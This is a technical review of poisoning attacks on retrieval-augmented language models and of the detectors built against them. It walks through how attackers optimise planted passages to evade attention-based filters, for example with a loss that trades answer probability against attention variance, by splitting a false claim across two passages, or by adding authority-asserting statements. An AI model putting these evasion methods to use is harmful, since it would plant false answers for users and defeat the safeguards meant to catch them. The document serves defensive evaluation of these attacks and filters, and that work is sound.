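Researchers were arguing about what attention explains before anyone used it to detect poisoned passages. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied mainly recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, on tasks such as classifying film reviews. They reasoned that if attention explained a prediction, it should agree with other measures of importance, such as how much deleting a word changes the output. The agreement was usually weak, and they could often find very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

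In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights for one input at a time while holding the rest of the network fixed, and that a trained model might never produce such weights. They instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They still found alternative weights, but these were less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. In their view, attention can offer one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

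In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained models to assign almost no attention to words they relied on, such as gendered pronouns when predicting a person's occupation. Accuracy hardly fell. Some networks carried the information through neighbouring words, and others offset the low weights with larger vectors.

This is the most worrying of the three results for a detector, but it required control over training. Someone who plants a passage controls only its text and can't change how the model computes attention or value vectors. A model can be trained so that a passage receives little attention but strongly influences the answer, but this doesn't establish whether text alone can produce the same effect in an ordinary model.

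### Tracing an answer back to its sources

More recent work starts from an answer already known to be bad and looks for the text that produced it. *TracLLM* (2025) does this for long inputs, mostly by removing text and measuring how the answer's probability changes. *AttnTrace* uses attention weights and, like the AV Filter, averages them over heads and layers and counts only the most attended tokens in each text. It then repeats the calculation on random subsets of the texts and averages the scores.

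The subsets are there to deal with repeated evidence. Tokens with identical key vectors, which determine their match scores, get identical weights, so if there are m of them, none can have a weight above 1/m. Wang and colleagues prove a more general bound for m tokens that push the model towards the same answer:

highest weight ≤ 1 ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × exp(−‖q‖ × √(2mλ/d)))

Here q is the query vector of the answer's first token, d is the length of the vectors, and λ measures how much the m key vectors differ. When the key vectors are identical, λ is zero and the bound is 1/m. The bound applies to a single head and leaves out much of a real model, but an experiment by Wang and colleagues was consistent with it. As they replaced genuine texts with poisoned ones, the highest attention weight on any poisoned token fell on average.

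Removal tests handle repetition even less well. If two passages state the same false answer and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so each has a measured effect of zero even though together they caused the answer. Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by averaging a passage's effect over every subset of the others, but even ten passages have 1,024 subsets to test.

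In tests on HotpotQA, 95% of the texts that *AttnTrace* picked out were malicious, compared with 80% for *TracLLM*. *AttnTrace* took about 10 seconds per answer, while *TracLLM* took more than 100. This is good evidence that attention can locate planted text, but weaker evidence that it can identify which texts changed the answer. The score depends on finding the planted texts, five per question by default, whether or not each one had an effect. A method that correctly reported that one of the five had no effect would score lower. The AV Filter's task is also harder, because it has to work without being told that the answer is bad.

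### What removing passages shows

Choudhary and colleagues claim, based on experiments, that attacks designed without regard to attention tend to leave a trace in it. They attribute this to the fact that pushing the model towards the target answer concentrates attention on the words that state or imply that answer. The claim covers only this class of attacks, and it could be true even if attention were a poor guide to influence elsewhere.

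The experiments give fairly good evidence that attention shows which passage moved the answer when an attack succeeds. The poisoned passage is almost certainly the cause of the false answer, since the genuine passages rarely support it, so the 86% detection rate measures how often the filter finds a known cause. The other 14% includes cases where the filter removed nothing because the variance was too low and cases where it removed the wrong passage.

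Clean sets provide a second test, though Choudhary and colleagues don't present it as one. If the most attended passage usually determined the answer, removing it should often turn a correct answer into a wrong one. They report removals and accuracy for Mistral-7B and Llama 2 on three question sets, with all tokens counted.

| Question set | Clean sets that lost a passage | Fall in clean accuracy | Correct answers lost per 100 removals |
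|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice RealtimeQA | 10% | 4.5 points | 45 |
| RealtimeQA | 25% | 6.5 points | 26 |
| Natural Questions | 36% | 4.5 points | 12–13 |

(The figures are averages over the two models, and the last column divides the fall in accuracy by the removal rate.)

On Natural Questions, where the filter removes passages most often, the removals seem to matter least. Many of those passages may have drawn attention without affecting the answer, or other passages may have supported the same answer, so losing one did no harm. These results aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations. The samples are also small, with only 100 questions per set for each model, and some of the lost answers may be due to reordering.

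### Poison that draws attention but fails

D-SCAN also detects failed attacks, so Ren and colleagues conclude that concentrated attention is a sign of a poisoned passage whether or not the attack succeeds. They also argue that attacks succeed by capturing attention, since D-SCAN is better at detecting successful ones. These claims are in some tension, because if attention also concentrates on the poison in failed attacks, that concentration can't be enough to make an attack succeed.

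A failed attack can still influence the model. Suppose a poisoned passage raises the probability of the target answer from 1% to 40%, while the correct answer has the other 60%. A model that always gives its most probable answer will still answer correctly, so the attack counts as a failure, even though the passage had a large effect that attention may have reflected. A model might also attend to a false claim while rejecting it, in which case attention would reflect a conflict between sources.

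D-SCAN's poisoned and genuine passages also differ in length, so a classifier could use length to recognise a failed attack without measuring influence. A useful test would be to remove each poisoned passage, record the change in the target answer's probability, and compare that change with the attention the passage received. If attention rose with the change even among failed attacks, the case that attention measures influence would be much stronger.

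### Steering attention on purpose

The ICML 2026 listing for *Eyes-on-Me* describes an attack made of swappable parts. The attack adds text that steers certain attention heads towards planted content. If attention were only a by-product of a passage's influence on the answer, steering it shouldn't help the attacker.

Chen, Huang and colleagues planted one document in a corpus of 1,000 and tested 18 combinations of question set, retriever and small language model. In most tests, they tried to make the model begin its answer with a fixed sentence rather than give a false fact. The average success rate, counting both retrieval and generation, was 57.8% with the steering text and 26.4% without it. Designing the steering text required white-box access to a retriever and a language model, but the text also worked on models the attacker couldn't inspect.

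The gain is weaker evidence about the language model's attention than it looks, because the attack also steers the retriever. In a test that counted only retrieved documents and added a warning to the model's instructions, the unsteered version succeeded 88.6% of the time, and the two steered versions 85.7% and 89.5%. Much of the overall gain may therefore come from getting the document retrieved. The comparison also looks doubtful because the unsteered version's success rates are identical across all three question sets and both retrievers, which suggests that Chen, Huang and colleagues didn't measure them separately for each combination.

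Another experiment gives better support for a causal link. With one model, retriever and topic, the attack succeeded 37.9% of the time when it steered heads whose attention correlated strongly with success, and 4.7% of the time when it steered heads with a strong negative correlation. But the test changed which heads were steered in both the retriever and the language model, and changing the text alters value vectors as well as attention weights. A cleaner test would alter the language model's attention weights directly, without changing the text.

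Chen, Huang and colleagues tested the attack against NPAS variance, the signal behind the AV Filter. With 35 versions of the steering text, the variance averaged 0.0657 for clean sets and 0.0649 or 0.0644 for attacked ones. On these figures, variance alone couldn't distinguish the two. The researchers attribute the small difference to steering only about 10–15% of heads, which is consistent with the calculation above.

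This doesn't show that the attack defeats the filter. Chen, Huang and colleagues give no success rate after filtering and don't say whether the planted document had the highest score. The filter's effect also depends on the units they used. If they computed NPAS in fractions instead of percentages, the usual threshold of 26.2 becomes 0.00262, and the filter would remove a passage from a typical set, whether or not the set was clean. In a poisoned set, that passage might well be the planted document. If they used percentages, a variance of 0.066 means attention was almost perfectly even, and the filter would remove nothing.

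### What the gap means for attackers and defenders

An attacker needs to influence the answer, but the AV Filter measures average attention. The filter would therefore underestimate the effect of any text that changes the answer mainly through a few heads or through other tokens. *Eyes-on-Me* suggests that such text exists, though Chen, Huang and colleagues did not design it to lower NPAS variance. But an attacker can't freely choose value vectors or how information moves through the model, and the words that state a target answer tend to attract attention.

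Some false alarms come from genuine passages that draw attention without affecting the answer. A better measure of influence could prevent these, but not false alarms about genuine passages that do affect the answer, such as the only one of ten retrieved passages that contains it.

TRACE, a detector that doesn't use attention, illustrates the second problem. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by its gradient, which measures how much a small change to the token's vector would change the probability of a chosen phrase. The detector first uses a generic phrase that introduces an answer and looks for high-scoring words that recur across passages. It then repeats the test with those words as the phrase and raises an alarm if high-scoring words still recur. Gradients are noisy too, and false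 alarms rose substantially when Chen, Chen and colleagues stopped excluding punctuation.

At a balanced setting, TRACE raised a false alarm on about 13% of ordinary clean sets. Chen, Chen and colleagues then collected 17 clean sets in which at least three passages directly supported the correct answer, and tested them with three models. TRACE raised a false alarm in 20 of these 51 tests (39%). In 16 of those 20, the words it flagged matched the correct answer. TRACE had found words that influenced the model, but they came from clean passages that agreed with one another.

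## What happens when an attacker optimises a passage against the detector?

When Choudhary and colleagues optimised passages to evade their own defence, the AV Filter, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 22% and peaked at 35%. Their attacker had full access to the model and to the genuine passages, and the search took up to five hours per question. The samples were small and the search was limited, so a stronger attack could well do better.

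### The objective

The attack starts with a passage made by PoisonedRAG's method, and a program then revises the wording to lower a single number, the loss:

loss = L₁ + λ × L₂

The first term, L₁, penalises missing the target answer. For a one-token answer, it equals −ln Pr(target answer), which is zero when the model is certain to give that answer and rises as the answer becomes less likely. The second term, L₂, is the variance of NPAS across the retrieved set, the quantity that the AV Filter compares with its threshold of 26.2. The weight λ sets how much the variance counts. Choudhary and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and kept 0.1 because it gave the highest ASR.

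The two terms conflict because the words that carry the false answer also draw the attention. Deleting the number 3 from the Sagrada Família passage would make it look more ordinary, but would also remove what leads the model to answer "three". The search has to find wording that still leads to the false answer while drawing less attention.

The table applies the formula to four invented passages, with λ at 0.1 and a one-token answer.

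| Invented passage | Chance of target answer | Variance | L₁ | 0.1 × L₂ | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 | The filter removes it |
| B | 1% | 20 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 6.6 | The model answers correctly |
| C | 60% | 25 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | The attack succeeds |
| D | 30% | 5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | The model answers correctly |

Passage A is like an ordinary attack, which is persuasive but conspicuous. Passage B is what remains if the attacker deletes the words that make it conspicuous. The attacker is searching for something like Passage C. Passage D has the lowest loss of the four but still fails, so a lower loss doesn't always mean a better attack.

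### The test

Choudhary and colleagues optimised the poisoned passages with two search methods, GCG and AutoDAN. Other researchers had developed both to produce jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to write things its developers trained it to refuse. They tested the attacks on Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, two open models from 2023, using 20 questions from each of three question sets. The poisoned passage always came last among the retrieved passages, and the filter counted attention to all tokens.

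The table compares the results with those for PoisonedRAG's original passages. All figures are percentages. The "missed" column gives the share of original passages that the filter failed to remove, counting only those that had fooled an undefended system.

| Model and questions | Original, no filter | Original, with filter | Original, missed | GCG, with filter | AutoDAN, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
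| Llama 2, multiple-choice RealtimeQA | 27.6 | 12.6 | 23 | 15 | 35 |
| Llama 2, RealtimeQA | 17.2 | 6.6 | 21 | 30 | 20 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | 5.8 | 3.6 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B, multiple-choice RealtimeQA | 30.0 | 8.4 | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B, RealtimeQA | 23.4 | 8.6 | 8 | 25 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 9.2 | 4.0 | 29 | 35 | 25 |
| Average | 18.9 | 7.3 | 19 | 23 | 21 |

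The 12 adaptive results average 22.1%, or 53 successes in 240 runs. Neither search method was clearly better than the other.

### How much did the optimisation add?

With the filter on, the average ASR was 7.3% for the original passages and 22.1% for the optimised ones, an apparent threefold gain. The optimised passages even did slightly better with the filter on than the original passages did without it (18.9%). Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the filter still keeps the ASR below that of an undefended system. This is true compared with prompt injection, which averaged 51% on the same models and questions without a defence, but not compared with PoisonedRAG, the attack from which the search started.

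Neither comparison uses the same questions for both ASRs. The ASRs for the original passages are averages over 100 questions. For the adaptive test, Choudhary and colleagues picked 20 questions per set, favouring those on which earlier attacks had worked. On multiple-choice RealtimeQA, PoisonedRAG had succeeded against each undefended model on nearly 30 of the 100 questions, enough to fill all 20 places. The undefended ASR on 20 questions picked that way would be close to 100%. The filter therefore probably cuts the ASR of optimised passages, and by more than a comparison with 18.9% suggests.

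The same selection exaggerates the gain from optimisation. The filter missed an average of 19% of the original passages that had worked on an undefended system. This is a better baseline for the adaptive test because both cover questions on which an attack had worked. It is probably somewhat too high, since a passage that gets past the filter can still fail and PoisonedRAG had worked on too few Natural Questions items to fill 20 places. Even so, 22% is only slightly higher than this baseline.

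The gain is clearest with Mistral-7B on the two versions of RealtimeQA, where the filter had missed only 5% and 8% of the original passages and the optimised ones succeeded 15–25% of the time. With Llama 2, there is no consistent gain. On multiple-choice questions, GCG's passages succeeded 15% of the time, while the filter had missed 23% of the originals, but that difference is too small to mean much with 20 questions. Choudhary and colleagues don't report how often the original passages got past the filter on the same 20 questions, which would have shown how much the search added.

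### What 20 questions can show

The 35% figure comes from only seven successes in 20 attempts, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 18% to 57%. The true rate for that combination could be below the overall average or above half.

The 35% result is also the highest of 12, and the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. If the true rate were 22% in all 12 combinations and the results were independent, there would be about an 80% chance of at least one reaching 35%. The differences between models, methods and question sets may therefore be mostly noise.

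The average is more reliable. Treating the 240 runs as independent gives an interval of about 17% to 28%, but the real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because both methods apparently ran on the same questions and a question that is easy for one is probably easy for the other. Choudhary and colleagues also ran the adaptive test only once, while they repeated their other experiments with five random seeds.

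### Why the result is a lower bound

A successful attack proves that an attacker can do at least that well, but a failed search proves much less because a better search might have succeeded. This search could have been stronger in several ways.

The simplest improvement would be to run both GCG and AutoDAN on each question and keep whichever passage worked. If the two methods were tested on the same 20 questions in each combination, this would have raised the average ASR to between 27% and 44%, depending on how often they succeeded on the same questions.

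Choudhary and colleagues also allowed the attack only 100 steps, whereas GCG usually takes 500 steps to optimise just 20 tokens, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). They stopped the search as soon as the variance fell below the filter's threshold, even if more steps might have made the target answer more likely. They chose λ using Llama 2 and GCG, then used the same value for the other model and the other method, although an attacker could adjust it for each question.

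The attack may also have optimised for slightly the wrong objective. The published algorithm computes the variance with the passages in the order given, but the filter reorders them first, so a passage that passes during the search could fail in the real filter. The objective also penalises uneven attention whatever its cause, even though the attack would also benefit if the filter discarded a genuine passage and kept the poisoned one.

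This lower bound applies to an attacker with full access, and most attackers have less. They may not know which genuine passages will be retrieved alongside theirs, and search results change. Choudhary and colleagues didn't test whether an optimised passage still works with a different retrieved set or a different model, and they leave open how to attack efficiently without full access. Their results therefore understate the danger from a well-informed attacker with a good search method, but may overstate it for attackers with less access.

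The test also measured stealth against only one detector. Optimisation can produce garbled text that a perplexity filter or a human moderator might catch, but Choudhary and colleagues don't report how fluent the optimised passages were.

### Is five hours per question too expensive?

The average time per question ranged from 6,233 to 18,617 seconds across the 12 combinations. The slowest, AutoDAN with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, took more than four days on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip for 20 questions. At the reported speeds, the whole experiment would have taken about 33 days on one chip, which explains why the samples were so small.

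Choudhary and colleagues describe these attacks as an extreme limit and not a practical threat, partly because of the computing time they need. That is reasonable for an attacker who wants to poison thousands of questions, but less convincing for one who cares about a single question, such as which product to buy or whether a company is solvent. The slowest search takes about five hours per question, which would cost about $16 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour (an assumed price). An attacker who needs one good passage can wait that long, even though it is slow for a researcher who has to repeat the search 240 times.

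Cryptographic systems are secure because breaking them would take more computation than any existing technology can supply. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence doesn't offer that kind of security if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can overcome it in a day. By this standard, the need for full access protects the AV Filter better than the computing time does.

### Rewording as an adaptive attack

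Other defences against retrieval poisoning have faced weaker adaptive tests. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, a text filter that retrieves more passages than the system needs, splits each one in two, and discards those whose halves have unusual perplexity or that resemble the question too closely. RAGuard detected between 92% and 99% of poisoned passages that had been paraphrased by GPT-4 or rewritten by hand.

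These high rates are weak evidence of how RAGuard would do against a capable attacker. On all five question sets, RAGuard caught the handwritten versions more often than PoisonedRAG's original passages. On MS MARCO, a collection of search questions, it missed 7.6% of the originals but only 0.8% of the handwritten ones. An attacker who saw this would go back to the originals. Cheng and colleagues call both attacks strong, but they don't describe giving the detector's scores to GPT-4 or the human writers. Without those scores, there would have been no way to tell which changes helped.

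RAGDefender, from *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025), looks for retrieved passages that share important words or have very similar meanings, on the theory that planted passages resemble one another. Kim and colleagues tested it on MS MARCO with twice as many poisoned passages as genuine ones. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the attacker substituted synonyms, 8% with paraphrases, and 15% when the attacker made the planted passages less similar to one another. Without a defence, that last attack succeeded 97% of the time.

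The test that reduced similarity is the most relevant because it targets the signal RAGDefender uses. A strategy that mixed the methods succeeded only 13% of the time, less often than reducing similarity alone. An attacker with more options should never do worse, since they can ignore the ones that don't help, so Kim and colleagues probably tested a fixed combination and didn't search for the best one.

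The test by Choudhary and colleagues is much more demanding. Their search used the model's attention weights at every step and directly targeted the number that triggers their filter. The higher ASR they report therefore doesn't show that the AV Filter is weaker than RAGuard or RAGDefender. The published figures can't be used to rank the three defences, because the attacks differ so much in strength.

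### Earlier detectors under adaptive attack

Researchers have studied attacks on detectors for longer in image recognition. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, such as a handwritten 7 labelled as a 1. When researchers couldn't stop classifiers from making these mistakes, some built detectors for the altered images instead.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors and defeated all of them. Five added no robustness against an attack designed for them, three added only a little, and two helped only with simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker didn't know about it, but when the attacker did, the attack succeeded every time with changes to the image only about 10% larger.

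Carlini and Wagner found that attacking a detector with the most obvious loss function often made it look much more robust than it was. This is a reason for caution about the AV Filter's adaptive test, which simply adds together the attacker's two goals, effectiveness and stealth.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading conferences and got around every one, though almost all of the original papers had tested adaptive attacks. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the tests were too weak to support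 the papers' claims, but they don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless.

Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in defences for language models. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Four of the 12 were detectors that classify text as safe or unsafe. An automated search guided by the detector's scores succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of these and 71% of the time against the fourth. Many of the successful texts looked harmless by themselves, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also have flagged many ordinary texts.

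Keeping a defence secret offered little protection. One of the 12 defences, MELON, runs the model a second time with a hidden instruction and compares the two runs. When the attacker knew nothing about this method, the search still succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 95% when the attacker knew it fully.

The attacks in the three studies got around all 35 defences, at least partly. This gives good reason to expect that a stronger attack would do better against the AV Filter, but doesn't prove it. An image attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount, while a text attacker has to choose among whole words. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based search, the family that includes GCG, still unreliable for text, and none of the 12 defences they tested uses attention weights. A passage that changes the answer has to affect the model somehow, but it doesn't follow that the effect must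 be detectable. Detectors that read hidden activations could face the same kind of attack, since an attacker with access to the model can compute those activations too.

### Why it helps to move last

A detector is a fixed rule, and an attacker who knows the rule can try passages against it in private until one gets through. Suppose a filter misses 14% of poisoned passages, which is roughly the AV Filter's average. If the attacker can produce different versions, each with an independent 14% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of n versions escapes is

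1 − 0.86ⁿ

The chance that at least one version of a passage evades the detector is 78% for ten versions and 95% for 20, assuming the versions are independent. Real versions aren't, because some questions are harder to attack than others, so these numbers are too high. But the calculation shows why a detection rate measured on randomly chosen passages doesn't apply to a passage that an attacker has selected. A directed search is also more efficient than random trials, since the attacker can use the result of each attempt to decide what to change next.

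The order of moves also explains why Choudhary and colleagues could report two results that seem to conflict. In their distinguishability game, the defender moved last and could use a signal that existing attacks had ignored, whereas the attacker moved last in the adaptive test. Both results can be true because the first concerns particular attacks and the second concerns a particular defence.

In practice, the defender sometimes moves last. A planted passage may stay on a web page for months while the defender changes the model, the threshold or the detector. A passage optimised for one version of the system may stop working after an update. How much this helps the defender depends on how well passages optimised for one model work on another, which the adaptive test didn't measure.

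### What a sound test requires

A sound evaluation starts by stating what the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker is unaware of the detector, a perfect-knowledge attacker knows everything about it, and a limited-knowledge attacker knows how it works but can't inspect the trained version. The AV Filter's main results cover zero-knowledge attackers, and its adaptive test covers perfect-knowledge attackers. For a public search engine, a limited-knowledge attacker is probably the most realistic. Such an attacker would optimise a passage on their own model and hope that it works on the real one.

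The GPT-4o case falls between these levels, and Choudhary and colleagues didn't include it in the adaptive test. When GPT-4o writes the answer, the filter uses attention from Mistral-7B. An attacker could download Mistral-7B and inspect the detector fully, but would have only black-box access to GPT-4o.

The attack must also fit the defence. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the complete system where possible, which for the AV Filter would include the reordering step. They also recommend a consistent loss function, one where a better score always means a stronger attack. The objective used against the AV Filter doesn't meet this condition, as passage D in the invented example shows. No single method defeated all 13 defences they attacked, so they conclude that nobody can fully automate this kind of testing.

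People as well as programs should therefore attack the defence. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants. In a set of cases that both the participants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all. Nobody has reported a similar contest against an attention-based filter. Such a contest would be especially informative because a person might state a false answer indirectly, in a way that a program changing one word at a time would miss.

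Evaluations should report false alarms alongside detection rates. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists this among Carlini and Wagner's recommendations, along with testing on more than one dataset. A defender can always catch more optimised passages by lowering the threshold, but this also discards more genuine ones. An adaptive test at a single threshold doesn't show how quickly false alarms rise as more optimised passages are caught.

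The results would be easier to interpret if testers also ran the original attack on the same questions, with and without the defence. If the adaptive attack does no better than the original, as with RAGuard's handwritten passages, the test hasn't found the defence's weak point. It would also help to increase the search budget until the ASR stops rising. The AV Filter's test used only one budget, so it's unclear whether 22% is near the limit for these methods or 500 steps would have doubled it.

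Finally, the sample has to be large enough. Measuring an ASR of about 22% to within five percentage points takes roughly 260 questions. The AV Filter's adaptive test averaged about 3.3 hours per question, so at that speed one H100 would need around five weeks for each combination of model, question set and search method.

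## Can influence be spread so that no passage stands out?

An attack can, to some extent, spread its influence so that no passage stands out. The AV Filter is triggered when one passage receives far more than its share of attention, so two passages can together receive more attention without triggering it than one passage could. An attack that divides its false claim between two passages still succeeded on 60–75% of questions with the filter running. But it did much worse against some filters that use other signals, and its success may come more from repeated attempts than from dividing the claim.

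### How much attention fits under the threshold

The filter acts when the variance of NPAS is above 26.2. Suppose m of the k retrieved passages are poisoned, each with an NPAS d percentage points above the even share of 100/k, and the other k − m passages have equal scores. Because all the scores sum to 100%, each of the others must be m × d ÷ (k − m) points below the even share. The variance is then

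variance = [m × d² + (k − m) × (m × d ÷ (k − m))²] ÷ k = m × d² ÷ (k − m)

Setting the variance to 26.2 gives the most attention that poisoned passages can take without triggering the filter. The table shows the results for ten passages. (The formula and figures are an illustration and do not come from Choudhary and colleagues.)

| Poisoned passages | Largest share for each | Combined share | Combined excess over an even share |
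|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 25.4% | 15.4 points |
| 2 | 20.2% | 40.5% | 20.5 points |
| 3 | 17.8% | 53.5% | 23.5 points |
| 4 | 16.3% | 65.1% | 25.1 points |

Three poisoned passages can take more than half of the attention. The last column shows a smaller effect because it excludes the attention that ordinary passages would receive anyway, which is 20% for two passages. Going from one poisoned passage to two raises the permitted excess by a third, and each further passage adds less.

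These figures are close to a best case for the attacker. Genuine passages never have exactly equal scores, and their differences add to the variance. If they added 10, two poisoned passages could together take only 36% of the attention before reaching the threshold. The split between the poisoned passages also has to be nearly even. Two passages with 20% each give a variance of 25, just below the threshold, but a 30–10 split of the same total gives 45. An attacker who can't see the model's attention weights has no direct way to control this split. The formula also doesn't show whether 40% of the attention is enough to change an answer.

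Variance falls when several poisoned passages attract attention, and based on the algebra, this appears to become a problem with as few as two poisoned passages. Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge the effect but describe it as a problem when poisoned passages are the majority.

An attacker can repeat the whole false claim in several passages, so that the attack can survive the loss of one. The attacker can also divide the claim among the passages, so that each looks less suspicious. Dividing the claim makes the attack more fragile, because it fails if the retriever misses any part or a filter removes one.

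### An attack that divides the claim

*InceptionRAG*, a paper for the 2026 ACM computer security conference CCS, presents an attack of the second kind. A model that reads both of its planted passages can infer a false answer to the question, but neither passage states that answer, so someone checking them one at a time would not find it.

It isn't obvious that this should defeat the AV Filter. The words of the target answer still appear in one passage, and in earlier attacks these words drew the most attention. Two corrupted passages in ten is also well within the minority that the filter is supposed to handle.

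InceptionRAG tested the attack on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, using corpora of 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model from early 2025, answered from ten retrieved passages. The attacker had only black-box access. Each of three retrievers returned both planted passages for at least 95% of questions, so needing both to be retrieved rarely hindered the attack.

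The team gave three earlier attacks the same budget of two passages: PoisonedRAG, prompt injection, and HijackRAG, which also plants commands. The table gives the new attack's ASR in percent, with the highest ASR among the earlier attacks in brackets.

| Filter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 (55.3) | 90.3 (80.0) | 83.3 (51.3) |
| AV Filter | 72.3 (16.7) | 75.3 (49.0) | 60.0 (36.7) |
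| MIS | 56.5 (32.0) | 78.6 (65.0) | 76.0 (49.6) |
| RAGForensics | 48.0 (9.6) | 51.0 (14.4) | 54.0 (10.0) |
| FilterRAG | 40.6 (23.3) | 15.3 (32.0) | 57.0 (37.0) |
| RAGDefender | 28.9 (20.1) | 24.4 (22.0) | 42.3 (25.0) |

The earlier attack with a 49% ASR under the AV Filter is PoisonedRAG. When Choudhary and colleagues planted only one of its passages among ten on HotpotQA, the ASR under the filter was between 11% and 29%, depending on the model and settings. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the algebra predicts a higher rate with two passages, even though each PoisonedRAG passage states the whole claim. Some of the evasion may therefore come from planting two passages instead of one.

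The MS MARCO results support this reading. With the AV Filter on, both PoisonedRAG and the new attack kept about 72% of their undefended ASR. The new attack still succeeded more often there, but only because it was already stronger without the filter. On the other two question sets, however, the new attack kept 82–83% of its undefended ASR, while PoisonedRAG kept 52% and 64%.

### What the other filters detect

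The attack did worst against RAGDefender and FilterRAG, which both examine the text of the retrieved passages. RAGDefender looks for passages that resemble one another. A model can only combine two passages if they have something in common, so splitting a claim between them may hide it from someone who reads only one but make the pair easier to spot. The planted passages also both contain words from the question, which helps them get retrieved.

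Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed FilterRAG. It uses a small language model to answer the question from each passage separately, then measures how densely the passage is packed with words from the question and that answer:

density = occurrences of matching words ÷ number of different words in the passage

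Words with similar meanings count as matches. The filter discards a passage if its density is 0.2 or higher, so a passage with 60 different words can contain at most 11 occurrences of matching words and still pass.

Edemacu and colleagues tested FilterRAG only against PoisonedRAG, with two of the four retrieved passages poisoned. With GPT-3.5, it cut the ASR from 82–94% to 3–9%. This is close to the lowest rate possible in their setup, because the model's answers contained the target on 1–8% of questions even without poison.

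The threshold matters a great deal. With GPT-4 on MS MARCO, the results were:

| Density threshold | ASR | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 32% | 46% |

A low threshold discards too many genuine passages, and a high one lets through too much poison. Edemacu and colleagues also built a version that uses a trained classifier to combine density with perplexity and other features. It usually preserved more accuracy but needs labelled examples of poison.

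Dividing a claim does little to lower this density, because each part still needs words that get it retrieved. On HotpotQA, FilterRAG cut InceptionRAG's ASR to 15.3%, compared with 32.0% for HijackRAG. InceptionRAG suggests that the word densities stand out because the attack's reasoning chain adds complexity to questions that already require several steps. A simpler possibility is that HotpotQA questions tend to be longer, so a passage that includes the question has more matching words. The paper tests neither explanation.

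*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system for investigating an attack after a user has reported a wrong answer. A language model checks one retrieved passage at a time, together with the question and the reported answer, to assess whether the passage pushes towards that answer. The system removes flagged passages, retrieves replacements, and repeats the process until it has a full set with none flagged.

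The detector classified at least 97.4% of passages correctly against three attacks that put the whole claim or command in each passage. Zhang and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. One added the correct answer, and the other added a statement that the passage supported that answer. Detection accuracy stayed above 96%, but both attacks made fixed changes instead of using the detector's results to search for better ones, and neither split the claim across passages.

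InceptionRAG used RAGForensics, an investigative tool, as a live filter. The filter kept the success rate of earlier attacks below 15%, but the attack that divides its claim between two passages still succeeded on 48–54% of questions. A judge that reads passages separately could easily miss a conclusion that needs both. However, a live filter runs before anyone has reported a wrong answer, and the paper doesn't mention giving the judge the target answer instead. The result is therefore weak evidence of how RAGForensics would perform in its original role. An investigator who knows the false answer could at least search for passages containing it, which should find one of the two.

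MIS, the remaining filter, keeps the largest group of passages that don't contradict one another. It performed poorly against the divided claim, perhaps because neither planted passage answers the question, so neither directly contradicts a genuine answer. But it also let most PoisonedRAG attacks through on HotpotQA and MS MARCO, so its weakness isn't limited to divided claims.

These results show that an attack can get past one filter and still be caught by another. They don't establish which filter is best, because the team reports no clean accuracy for any of the five. RAGDefender might have done well partly by removing more text. The team also tested the filters one at a time, so it is unclear how the attack would do against two in sequence.

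### Dividing the claim or trying again?

Dividing the claim between two passages did not make the attack strong on its own. With no filter, the two passages alone succeeded on 42% of Natural Questions items, compared with 55.3% for prompt injection. Adding short statements that assert the text's authority or tell the model to link the passages raised the success rate to 88%.

The results with Gemini and no filter separate the stages, in percent:

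| Version of the attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additions | 42.0 | 66.0 | 40.0 |
| Random additions | 50.0 | 73.0 | 41.3 |
| The same optimised additions for every question | 50.0 | 65.0 | 22.0 |
| Additions adapted to each question | 88.0 | 90.3 | 83.3 |

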